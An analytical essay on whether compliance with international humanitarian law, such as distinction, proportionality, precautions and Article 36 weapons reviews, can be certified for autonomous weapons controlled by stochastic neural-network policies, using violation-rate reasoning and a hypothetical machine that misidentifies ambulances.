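# Can legal compliance be certified for a stochastic policy?

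## What would have to be certified

A stochastic policy is a decision rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, so identical situations can lead to different actions. Engineers usually produce one by training a neural network, which can steer a robot, drive a car or operate a weapon. The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, limits what a weapon's users may attack and how. A certificate of legal compliance would be an authority's formal statement, based on stated evidence, that a system controlled by such a policy meets those legal requirements. Lawyers, test engineers and computer scientists all have relevant methods, but they do not all mean the same thing by compliance.

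The weapons at issue are autonomous weapon systems. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the US Department of Defense's definition as standard, which covers any weapon that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They note that this broad definition includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Except for landmines, armed forces have mostly used such weapons cautiously. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always step in. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening those limits while adding machine learning.

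Governments have discussed new rules for more than ten years. On 4 September 2026 a UN Group of Governmental Experts adopted a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in a network of sensors and computers, this combination can change with the circumstances. A certifier would then have no fixed object to certify. In November the states that had set up the group failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it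 binding. For now a certificate would have to refer to the existing rules, above all those in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

In a hypothetical system, a commander marks out an area on a map, sets a time limit and activates a single armed machine with its own sensors. Until the time runs out, the machine searches the area for military vehicles and attacks the ones it selects, without an operator confirming each target. Its neural network stopped learning before the machine left the factory. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft the expert group has since replaced, would have states set similar limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

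### Three sources of uncertainty

The policy π assigns probability π(*a* | *s*) to action *a* in situation *s*. The vehicle-hunting machine's actions might be to fire, hold fire or keep tracking. If one action has probability 1 in each situation, though not necessarily the same action, the policy is deterministic.

Some of the uncertainty about what the machine will do comes from the policy's random choice of actions. The network produces probabilities, and the software draws an action from them with a random-number generator. This randomness is useful in training because it exposes the network to the results of many different actions. Developers sometimes leave it in afterwards so that an opponent cannot learn the pattern.

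The environment also adds randomness. The commander does not know which vehicles will drive into the area, in what light, or whether a given truck will be carrying soldiers or a family. Even a deterministic policy can therefore have uncertain outcomes. A landmine explodes whenever enough pressure is applied, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. Sensors add to the uncertainty because situations that differ in law can look alike to a machine. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who is laying down a rifle to surrender and another who is about to shoulder one. If both produce the same sensor reading, the network has to assign both the same probabilities.

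Another source of uncertainty is that people don't fully know what the trained network has learned. Its probabilities for every possible camera image are fixed once training stops, but nobody knows most of them, because there are too many possible images to test and the network's internal calculations don't translate into reasons a person can read. A network might respond to tanks, or to the muddy ground on which tanks stood in the training pictures. More investigation can reduce this ignorance, but it can't tell a commander in advance how a random draw will turn out.

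Fixing the random seed removes random choice by the policy, but it does not solve the whole problem. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula with a starting value, the seed, so with the same seed and the same inputs the machine will take the same action every time. Suppose the network fires with probability 0.02 on farm trucks whose outline resembles that of an army truck. With a fixed seed, an engineer who replays one encounter will always see the same result, which helps in tracing a fault. But no two trucks arrive at quite the same angle or in quite the same light. The seed helps determine which trucks the machine fires on, but averaged over the possible seeds, it still fires on two in every hundred such trucks.

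In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) singles out non-deterministic AI as making autonomous weapons less predictable. If "non-deterministic" refers to random draws by the software, the emphasis seems misplaced, because fixing the random seed hardly helps a commander predict a network that nobody understands. The ICRC comes closer to the real problem in its legal position paper, where it objects to opaque systems whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain.

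A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to certify, because π would change after testing. Lundgren and Wood think that such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing that a military needs before fielding a weapon. The 2025 draft would also have had states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning. The network in the example is frozen for these reasons.

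### The rules

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* contains the basic rule, Article 51 applies it to people and Article 52 to things. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

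The phrase about circumstances matters for the example because "military vehicle" can mean two things. A tank is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one an hour after activation. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move troops is a military objective by use, and only while that use lasts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian service before the strike arrives. For that reason the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the experts' draft contained this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not. A machine that attacks only tanks would be much easier to certify than one that also attacks trucks. Tanks have crews, though, and Article 41 prohibits making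 a crew member who is clearly surrendering the object of attack.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts made before the attack, so the number of civilians a strike actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful. The treaty does not define "excessive" or specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

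Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires attackers to take constant care and do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Those who plan or decide on an attack must choose their weapons and methods with the aim of reducing that harm. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the example, no operator looks at the individual target, so it is unclear to whom either fact would become apparent.

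All these duties fall on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS wrote in its 2025 draft. Strictly speaking, a policy can therefore neither comply with the law nor break it, and "the policy complies" is shorthand for a claim about the people who use it. That claim could be about the commander's judgment. In the ICRC's view, each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins at activation, so the commander has to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike beforehand, over the whole area and period. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On its reading, a commander who activates a system against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack.

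Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds the parties to the Protocol, which numbered 175 states as of June 2025 and did not include the United States, Israel or India. However, *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats the article as codifying an older customary duty of good faith, which would also bind other states.

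### Testing, verification, validation, review and certification

These five words overlap in ordinary speech, and much confusion about autonomous weapons comes from mistaking one kind of result for another.

Engineers test the system by running it, in the field or in simulation, and recording what it does. A statistical acceptance test is a trial with a sample size and pass mark fixed in advance, and it bounds the violation rate at a stated confidence.

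Verification checks a system against a specification, the precise statement of a requirement. "Never fire outside the boundary" is a good specification because a programmer can write it as a condition on coordinates. "Fire only at military objectives" is a poor one because, in the ICRC's view, the legal definitions call for judgments of context and value that nobody can reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies the specification. It can yield a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a computer can check. The certificate proves a bound on the violation rate but is not a legal approval.

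Validation checks whether the specification was right for the job. Suppose the developers specify that the machine may fire only at vehicles with caterpillar tracks and a hot engine, and the software follows this without error. It would pass verification even though it would also fire on a bulldozer.

A legal review is a judgment by lawyers acting for a state, and the Protocol requires one kind, the Article 36 review. The 2025 draft listed legal reviews and testing as separate measures. It included testing so that the weapon's capabilities and limitations would be understood, and it set no pass mark.

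When an authority certifies a system, it puts its name to a claim about that system. It needs to connect the claim to its assumptions and to the test results, proofs and legal opinions that support it. Engineers do this with a structured argument called an assurance case. Article 36 requires a determination but does not mention certificates, so a certifying authority would have to decide what its certificate asserts.

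### Three claims a certificate might make

There are three main candidates:

- No act of the system will breach the law.
- Breaches are rarer than a stated rate under stated conditions.
- People who keep to stated limits can use the system lawfully.

A layman would probably take "certified" to mean that no act will breach the law. That claim covers every situation the system could meet within its operating conditions (the places, times, targets, weather and other limits within which it is approved for use) and every action to which the policy gives any probability, so one counterexample disproves it. The claim is especially hard to support for stochastic policies because many networks end in a softmax, a step that turns scores into probabilities that are always greater than zero. "Fire" therefore keeps some tiny probability even when the camera shows a school bus. Developers can add separate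 software to block the shot, but that software then has to recognize the bus.

A claim about rates allows for some breaches and puts a ceiling on them. The violation rate is the probability that one encounter or mission, drawn from stated conditions, ends in a breach of a stated rule. For single encounters it can be written as

*p* = Σₛ *d*(*s*) Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *v*(*s*, *a*)

where *d*(*s*) is the probability of meeting situation *s* under the operating conditions, and *v*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if action *a* in that situation breaches the rule and 0 if it does not. Each factor brings its own trouble. Ignorance of the network is ignorance of π. The distribution *d* is a guess about a future battlefield, on which an enemy will be trying to make the guess wrong. And *v* is a legal judgment. For proportionality the description of *s* even has to include what the attacker could foresee, because the rule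 concerns expected harm.

The choice between encounters and missions changes the figures considerably. If one vehicle in a hundred is a farm truck of the confusing kind, and the machine fires on such trucks with probability 0.02, then *p* is 0.0002, or one wrongful strike in 5,000 encounters. Over a deployment with 500 encounters, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰, a little under one in ten. That calculation assumes the encounters are independent, which would not hold for a convoy of identical farm trucks, since a network that misidentifies one of them is likely to misidentify the rest.

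The claim about lawful use concerns the people who use the machine. A certificate might state that a commander can meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions if they activate the machine only in this area, for no more than two hours, against tanks and with no civilian traffic present. This claim is closest to the wording of Article 36, which includes the words "some or all circumstances". It offers no assurance about a commander who ignores the limits, and it is of little use if nobody can check the limits at the moment of activation. For instance, a commander can know whether civilian traffic is absent only with surveillance of the area.

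If no act of the system can breach the law, its violation rate is zero. But good behavior by the system does not guarantee that its use is lawful. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who activates the system without knowing what besides enemy vehicles might trigger it has made an indiscriminate attack, even if by luck only tanks drive past. An engineer may be able to show a violation rate, such as firing on a farm truck once in 5,000 encounters, but whether a commander who knows that rate may lawfully activate the system is a question for lawyers.

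## Whether a legal duty can be met with a probability

Some rules in the law of armed conflict set a maximum failure rate. The Technical Annex to *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when, for example, its battery runs out, and with both mechanisms combined, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid mines outside marked and guarded areas must meet the same limits. The treaty has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

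An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 unexploded after a month, and up to ten in working order after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up must disable 99 per cent of the remaining mines. The Annex limits the combined failure rate. Testing the mechanisms separately and multiplying their failure rates (10 per cent of 1 per cent is one in a thousand) gives that combined rate only if the failures are independent. A manufacturing fault that ruined both mechanisms in the same mines would make it higher.

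A laboratory could certify a mine against these limits by activating a large batch, waiting, and counting how many still work. Interpreting the results requires no legal judgment, because whether a mine still works on day 120 is a physical fact.

The limits cover only a small part of what makes a mine lawful, though. A mine that works as designed can kill a child on its second day in the ground. Article 3 of the same treaty prohibits placing mines where the expected civilian harm would be excessive and requires all feasible precautions, but it gives no figures for either. A state that meets the limits is still responsible for the mines that fail and must clear them after the fighting ends. The treaty requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible", again without a number. According to the ICRC, most states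 considered numerical limits insufficient for anti-personnel mines and soon banned the mines outright, in 1997.

### Effort and outcome

Additional Protocol I sets no numerical limit on errors in distinction, proportionality or precautions. A reader could take this to mean that no error is acceptable, or that the acceptable amount depends on the case. The civil-law distinction between duties of result and duties of conduct helps here. A duty of result requires a particular outcome, as when a courier undertakes to deliver a parcel, while a duty of conduct requires proper effort, as when a doctor agrees to treat a patient but doesn't promise a cure.

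The duty to verify targets is one of conduct. Sari (2026) reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters of the Protocol considered two versions in the early 1970s. One said that attackers "shall ensure" that they have identified their targets as military objectives, while the other required them only to take all reasonable steps to ensure it. The British delegate objected that "shall ensure" implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the Belgian delegate argued that only a duty of means made sense for precautions. The conference settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible".

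Feasible measures are those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several states adopted this definition when they ratified the Protocol, and *Amended Protocol II* contains it too. A commander may take into account the danger to soldiers sent for a closer look, or a shortage of reconnaissance aircraft. The standard therefore changes with the circumstances. An army that acquires a better camera may have to use it, and a level of error that was unavoidable last year may be avoidable now. A certificate based on what was feasible at the time of testing would go out of date even if the weapon never changed.

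The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule also refer to the attacker's perspective before the strike. The attacker has to consider all reasonably foreseeable civilian harm, which the ICRC interprets to include indirect effects, such as those of damaging a city's infrastructure. A speculative military advantage cannot be weighed against that harm.

The treaty's word "expected" can be confused with the statistical term. A strike that is certain to kill one civilian and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing ten have the same expected number of deaths. The treaty doesn't require commanders to treat them as equivalent, or to multiply deaths by their probability. Probabilities matter to what a commander should expect, but an engineer who calculates a single expected-casualty figure has not yet made the legal assessment.

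The prohibition on attacking civilian objects looks stricter. Article 52 provides that they shall not be "the object of attack" and does not mention feasibility. If this were a duty of result, every strike on a civilian truck would breach it. But a gunner who hits a civilian truck that he took for a tank has arguably not made the truck the object of his attack. Whether he complied then depends largely on how sure he had to be that it was a tank.

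### Doubt and mistake

Additional Protocol I has a rule for uncertainty. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. It does not define doubt, and armies disagree about how much of it should stop an attack. Sari collects the main positions:

| Source | When an attack may proceed |
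|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is military |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" remains |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Sari argues that the certainty required varies with the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting the target wrong, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold.

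These positions give good reason to think that the law allows some error. Suppose an army attacks only when it is at least 95 per cent sure that a target is military, and its estimates are accurate, so that 95 per cent of the targets it is 95 per cent sure about are military. Up to one strike in twenty will then hit something else, although the army followed its rule each time. Under the Norwegian standard, strikes on the most doubtful permissible targets could go wrong almost half the time. The overall rate would be lower, since most targets are not borderline. But any threshold short of certainty allows some mistakes, and hardly any attack in a war could meet a threshold of certainty.

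International courts have also allowed for mistakes. In the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that an object was contributing to military action. The belief needs a basis, and when the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not simply assert that enemy forces might have been inside. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none. Both cases were criminal trials of individuals, and a state may still have broken its own obligations even if a mistake saves its commander from conviction.

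So a violation rate above zero does not by itself make using a weapon unlawful, but showing that a low rate makes it lawful would take much more argument.

### Right 990 times in 1,000

Suppose the vehicle-hunting machine from the earlier example meets 1,000 vehicles in a trial and acts correctly 990 times, either by firing on a military vehicle or by holding fire on a civilian one. The other ten vehicles are the only ambulances in the trial, and it fires on all of them. Its error rate is 1 per cent overall but 100 per cent for ambulances.

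The law of armed conflict gives medical vehicles special protection, and the duty to verify targets expressly includes checking for it. A commander who sends this machine down a road that ambulances use can expect it to attack every one it meets. The same commander might be able to use it lawfully at sea, against radar sites on an uninhabited island, or anywhere else an ambulance could not be. The 99 per cent figure is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help to distinguish them.

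A violation rate measured on one road does not carry over to another. If one vehicle in five near a field hospital is an ambulance, the machine will be right only 80 per cent of the time there, even though its network has not changed. The violation rate depends on the distribution of situations *d* as well as on the policy π, and in this case it depends mostly on *d*.

Accuracy also lumps together errors that differ in law. Holding fire on a tank doesn't break the rule of distinction, yet it counts as an error just as attacking an ambulance does. A machine that spared all ten ambulances but failed to fire on fifty tanks would be right only 950 times out of 1,000, so a procurement officer who compared the totals would prefer the machine that attacks ambulances.

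A confidence score may not help either. Suppose the network attaches a confidence of 99 per cent to its decision about every vehicle, ambulances included. The score is accurate over the whole trial, because the machine is right 99 per cent of the time. An army that required 95 per cent confidence in each encounter could still destroy all ten ambulances. The score is informative about a particular target only if it is accurate for targets of that kind, and someone has to decide which kinds matter.

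An average is a poor answer to a legal duty that applies to each attack. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the defence tried to justify attacks by the military character of the zones they hit. The appeals judges rejected this argument and required findings on who was under attack in each incident. Sari finds the same focus on the individual target in the wording of Article 57, in its drafting history and in military manuals. The ICRC likewise holds that every strike by an autonomous weapon must comply with the law.

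One doctrine does group strikes together. When they assess proportionality, at least eleven states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, measure military advantage against an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this where several strikes serve one aim, such as disabling an air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event with defined limits. But the doctrine concerns only how military advantage is measured. It would not let an army offset an attack on an ambulance with 990 correct decisions about other vehicles. Nor could the army excuse the attack as collateral damage, because the proportionality rule weighs harm incidental to an attack on a military objective, and here the machine selected the ambulance as its target.

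An average can still be evidence about one attack. If a commander knows only that the machine errs once in a hundred encounters, and has no reason to think the next one is unusual, the figure supports a reasonable belief that the next strike will be correct. It no longer supports that belief if the commander learns something that makes the next encounter unusual, such as that the road leads to a hospital.

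Knowledge of the error rate also affects the defence of mistake of fact, which depends on a false belief. A commander who has read that the machine fires on ambulances, and who activates it where ambulances are driving, has no false belief about what will happen. Critics of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that once trials have revealed an error rate, later errors within that rate are no longer innocent.

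This argument cannot apply to every known error rate. All commanders know that intelligence is sometimes wrong and that pilots sometimes misidentify vehicles, and the law has never treated that general knowledge as making their next attack unlawful. Whether knowledge of errors makes an attack unlawful depends on what the commander could do with it. If the errors all involve ambulances, the commander can avoid ambulance routes or have an operator check each target, and going ahead without such measures is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. If ten errors have no discernible pattern, the only decision left may be whether a 1 per cent risk leaves too much doubt to attack at all. A state could not protect its commanders by telling them only the total number of errors, because sorting ten errors by type of vehicle takes very little effort, and not doing so would itself be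 a failure to do what was feasible.

### Who has to verify the target

So far the machine's performance has counted as evidence for a human belief. But an autonomous weapon selects its target after the commander activates it, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine's own checks can satisfy a duty that binds people.

Sari breaks verification into four tasks. Attackers gather information, assess its reliability, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they assessed. The last task, which Sari calls individuation, makes autonomy difficult. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. At activation, the commander has no particular object to check. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at that point,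 so it continues after launch.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for radar signals, shows how people and machines might divide the work. People decide beforehand that the hostile air-defence radars in its stored library are lawful targets, and how close a match has to be. The weapon then identifies individual radars by comparing each signal it detects with the library. It dives on a match and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. Its task is fairly simple because the signal itself places the target in the legal category. A network that recognizes vehicles in camera images has to rely on substitutes for that category, such as outline or heat. The ambulance errors would arise when a substitute that works for most vehicles fails for one type.

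The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people cannot delegate the determination that an attack is lawful. It therefore holds that the commander must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before activation. Sari objects that this would make every use of an autonomous weapon unlawful, because one part of verification cannot happen until the machine has found its target. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

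The objection is weaker when the commander knows the area well. A commander who knows that every vehicle in a closed valley is an enemy tank doesn't need to know which tank will appear first. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on target types, area, duration and the presence of civilians are meant to create roughly that situation. Sari's point remains strong on an ordinary road, where the commander's knowledge of the class cannot establish the status of each vehicle.

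According to Sari, Article 57 does not reserve verification for humans. A machine could carry out all four tasks if it can verify targets above the required threshold of doubt and if the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. If people could feasibly verify targets with greater confidence, they must do so, other things being equal. Sari would not require human checks, however, if they slowed an attack until its military advantage had almost disappeared. Test results therefore have a direct legal role, because they help show whether a reasonable commander would accept the machine's checks. This approach also leaves a good deal to judgment, because somebody has to weigh speed against the extra mistakes it will cause.

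Even excellent verification would not settle whether an attack is proportionate. Both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on the particular target, so on Sari's reading that assessment, too, has to wait until the machine has selected one. The machine could send its sensor data to a person, who would then decide, though this slows the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply and considers present AI systems unable to make the contextual and value-based judgment it requires. Or its developers could program it to abort whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. An engineer can test such a rule far more easily than a judgment about what is excessive, but the weapon would often abort attacks and may still damage some civilian property.

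### The comparison with soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with the soldiers they would replace. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, reports the argument that machines could reduce atrocities because the stress of combat does not impair their decisions. Critics reply that machines lack the contextual understanding to tell fighters from civilians in a city. One could try to settle the dispute by approving a machine once its error rate is no higher than a soldier's.

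That test needs a measured error rate for soldiers in the same conditions, and the argument about stress doesn't provide one. Even if it did, comparing total errors could be badly misleading. Suppose soldiers facing the same 1,000 vehicles make twenty errors, spread evenly over all types. On average they would fire on 0.2 of the ten ambulances. The machine makes only ten errors, but it fires on all ten ambulances. A soldier who had done that could hardly rely on a good record with other vehicles, and it is hard to see why the commander of a machine should be able to.

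Soldiers also have different weaknesses. One may be careless about markings and another too quick to fire at night. Every copy of a network has the same weakness, so an army that deploys five hundred copies repeats one error five hundred times. The people who approved the network could have foreseen all of those errors.

The more basic problem is that the law requires attackers to do what is feasible, not to match an average soldier. If a machine makes as many mistakes as a soldier, but a soldier checking the machine's targets would catch half of its mistakes, the army may have to provide that check. The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot justify leaving out a precaution by pointing to the weapon it chose. If another weapon would have let the attacker warn civilians or cancel the attack at the last minute, the rules may require that weapon instead.

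Supporters still have a point if the comparison is made separately for each kind of encounter. A machine that handled ambulances, buses, surrendering crews and every other relevant kind of encounter better than soldiers do would be a safer means of attack, and the duty to choose means that minimize civilian harm could favour using it. But showing that it did better with each kind of target, under stated operating conditions, is much harder than showing a lower total.

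### Whether unpredictable weapons need their own ban

The ICRC (2021) based its call for new rules on the difficulty of anticipating and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons. Its current legal argument starts from the existing ban on weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. To direct a weapon, a commander must know what will trigger it and what will follow. If an opaque network makes that impossible, activating the weapon is what the ICRC calls "blind firing". A weapon that has this defect in all its normal uses is indiscriminate by nature and already illegal.

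The ICRC applies this reasoning to probabilities when it discusses complex swarms, whose members can together produce behaviour that nobody programmed. People can predict such a swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions tied to the inputs they anticipate. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that complex swarms that use machine learning would likely be indiscriminate.

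The ICRC wants a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules imply, and because early bans have worked well. States prohibited blinding lasers, for example, before any army had fielded them. The ICRC also wants to go further than existing law. In August 2026 it asked states to add to the Geneva text a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call in December.

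The opposing view is that existing law is enough, because its rules apply to any technology and already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct, and commanders remain responsible whatever they use. On this view, a special ban would either repeat the law or exclude machines that might one day verify targets better than people do. Sari's reading of Article 57 supports part of this case, although Sari wants states to specify which tasks they may delegate. In the Geneva talks, several delegations objected that the proposed standard of human control was vague and did not clearly reflect an existing rule. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument during November's review conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that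 Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

Both sides can agree that firing a weapon blindly is unlawful and still disagree about a frozen network that testers have studied thoroughly but cannot explain. The ICRC does not insist on certainty. Its proposed ban covers weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and it asks that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. Good trial data could let a commander predict how often the network will fire on each type of vehicle in the trial. A certificate could rest on such data unless the commander must also be able to explain the network's behaviour, which no number of successful trials will make possible.

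The ambulance example partly supports the demand for an explanation. The trial exposed the fault only because it happened to include ten ambulances. Without them, the machine would have scored 100 per cent. If the testers had known that the network was responding to, say, a high rectangular body, they would have had a reason to test it on an ambulance.

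## What a weapons review under Article 36 can conclude

Testers discovered that the vehicle-hunting machine attacks ambulances, but they would have missed this if the trial hadn't happened to include ten of them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and a lawyer doing that review before the army bought the machine could have told the testers to include ambulances.

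In the 1970s, some states drafting the Protocol proposed an international body to assess new weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the proposal did not win widespread support, and Article 36 leaves the assessment to each state. The reviewers therefore work for the government that wants the weapon, and no outside authority checks their conclusions.

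### What triggers a review

The duty to review a new weapon begins as soon as a state studies it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads "study" broadly, so a ministry that pays a university to research a weapon already has to review it. The first review can be brief, but reviews should become more thorough once development begins. If the reviewers approve the weapon during development, a shorter review may be enough before it enters service.

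A state that buys a finished weapon also has to review it. It cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another state's evaluation, according to the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes. The British Ministry of Defence follows the same rule in its published procedure, even for equipment that another country's forces have reviewed and already use. If the maker tested the vehicle-hunting machine in a desert and the buyer expects to fight in suburbs, the maker's results could be accurate but of little use to the buyer.

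Article 36 also covers new means and methods of warfare, and these categories determine how much of a system the reviewers examine. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of drones. The Netherlands and Switzerland have explained that reviewers of a missile system must also consider its targeting sensor. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon, from detecting a rocket to intercepting it, because nothing interrupts the sequence. By the same reasoning, a review of the vehicle-hunting machine would have to cover its cameras and its network as well as its gun or missile.

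Buchan would also require reviews of Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, although humans make the final decision. He classes them as means of warfare. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so whether American lawyers examine such software could depend on how it is classified.

Changes to an existing weapon can make it count as new under Article 36. Buchan would require another review after any material change, such as reprogramming defensive cyber software to attack an enemy's networks, but not after a change that only reduces a drone's weight.

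### Who conducts it, and with what evidence

Article 36 does not require any particular body to conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, while others could convene a group when they need one or leave the review to a single official. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because a legal adviser in the field may not understand the technology and has no engineers to ask.

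The ICRC guide calls for a group of legal, military, medical, technical and environmental experts. They may have to read test results, computer models, technical specifications, ballistics data, and studies of the weapon's effects on health and the environment. Buchan adds the training process to this list for a trained network. The lawyers need to understand the weapon well enough to follow the engineers' explanations, and if a private company developed it, they may need to question the company's staff.

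A useful file on the vehicle-hunting machine would include the source of its training images, the conditions of each trial and the results for each type of vehicle. The overall result alone would hide the problem with ambulances. Lawyers may be most useful before the trial starts, when they can still list the protected people and objects that the testers need to include. Without that list, an engineer might group ambulances with vans, although they are a separate legal category.

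A review can reach the wrong conclusion even when its file is complete. Developers often cannot explain why a network behaves as it does, so Buchan warns that a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be biased or omit situations that will arise in use. A system that keeps learning may develop behaviour that nobody tested. An opponent might also hack the system, or alter the appearance of a school bus so that the network classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

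Buchan's remark about luck needs some qualification, because a machine that classifies 10,000 vehicles correctly has not been lucky the way a gambler is. But it may be relying on some feature of the test site, like the muddy ground in the earlier example, and reviewers cannot tell from the score whether the next battlefield will have that feature.

The disguised bus raises a different problem. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They do not have to reject a machine because a commander could send it into a crowded market against instructions. But deception by an enemy is not misuse by the user, and every army expects its enemies to try it. If a trick is easy and well known, it is hard to see how reviewers could leave it out of the expected use.

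### Which rules the reviewers apply

Once the reviewers have established that Article 36 applies, they check whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If the vehicle-hunting machine carried a laser designed to blind people, the review could end there. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a version with an ordinary anti-tank missile would pass this step.

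The general rules of international law prohibit weapons that cause combatants superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The rule on suffering adds little here, because having a computer launch an anti-tank missile does not worsen the injuries it causes. The rule on indiscriminate weapons matters a great deal, because the network directs the missile.

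The article also refers to "any other rule of international law" that binds the state. Buchan takes this to include environmental law and human rights law. For instance, reviewers of an AI system for mass surveillance would have to consider the right to privacy, and those in Europe would also have to apply an eight-part test from the European Court of Human Rights.

Lawyers disagree about whether the list also includes the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. If reviewers had to apply it as a separate rule, it could severely restrict machines that select human targets. Buchan finds no support for this in state practice and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States has also denied that the clause prohibits any particular weapon. On this view, reviewers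 could approve a machine that most of the public finds abhorrent. Article 36 also does not require them to assess a weapon's ethics, cost or military usefulness, although a state may want all three assessed.

British reviewers also consider how the law is likely to change. Buchan says such checks are meant to save money, because a weapon that takes years to develop may be illegal by the time it is ready.

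### Why autonomy changes the task

Reviewers of a rifle consider the wounds its bullets cause and whether a soldier can aim it, but they do not have to decide whom the soldier will shoot. Buchan, citing the British manual on the law of armed conflict, notes that commanders usually judge compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions because they know more about the situation on the battlefield. Reviewers can therefore approve a rifle without knowing how well its users tell fighters from civilians.

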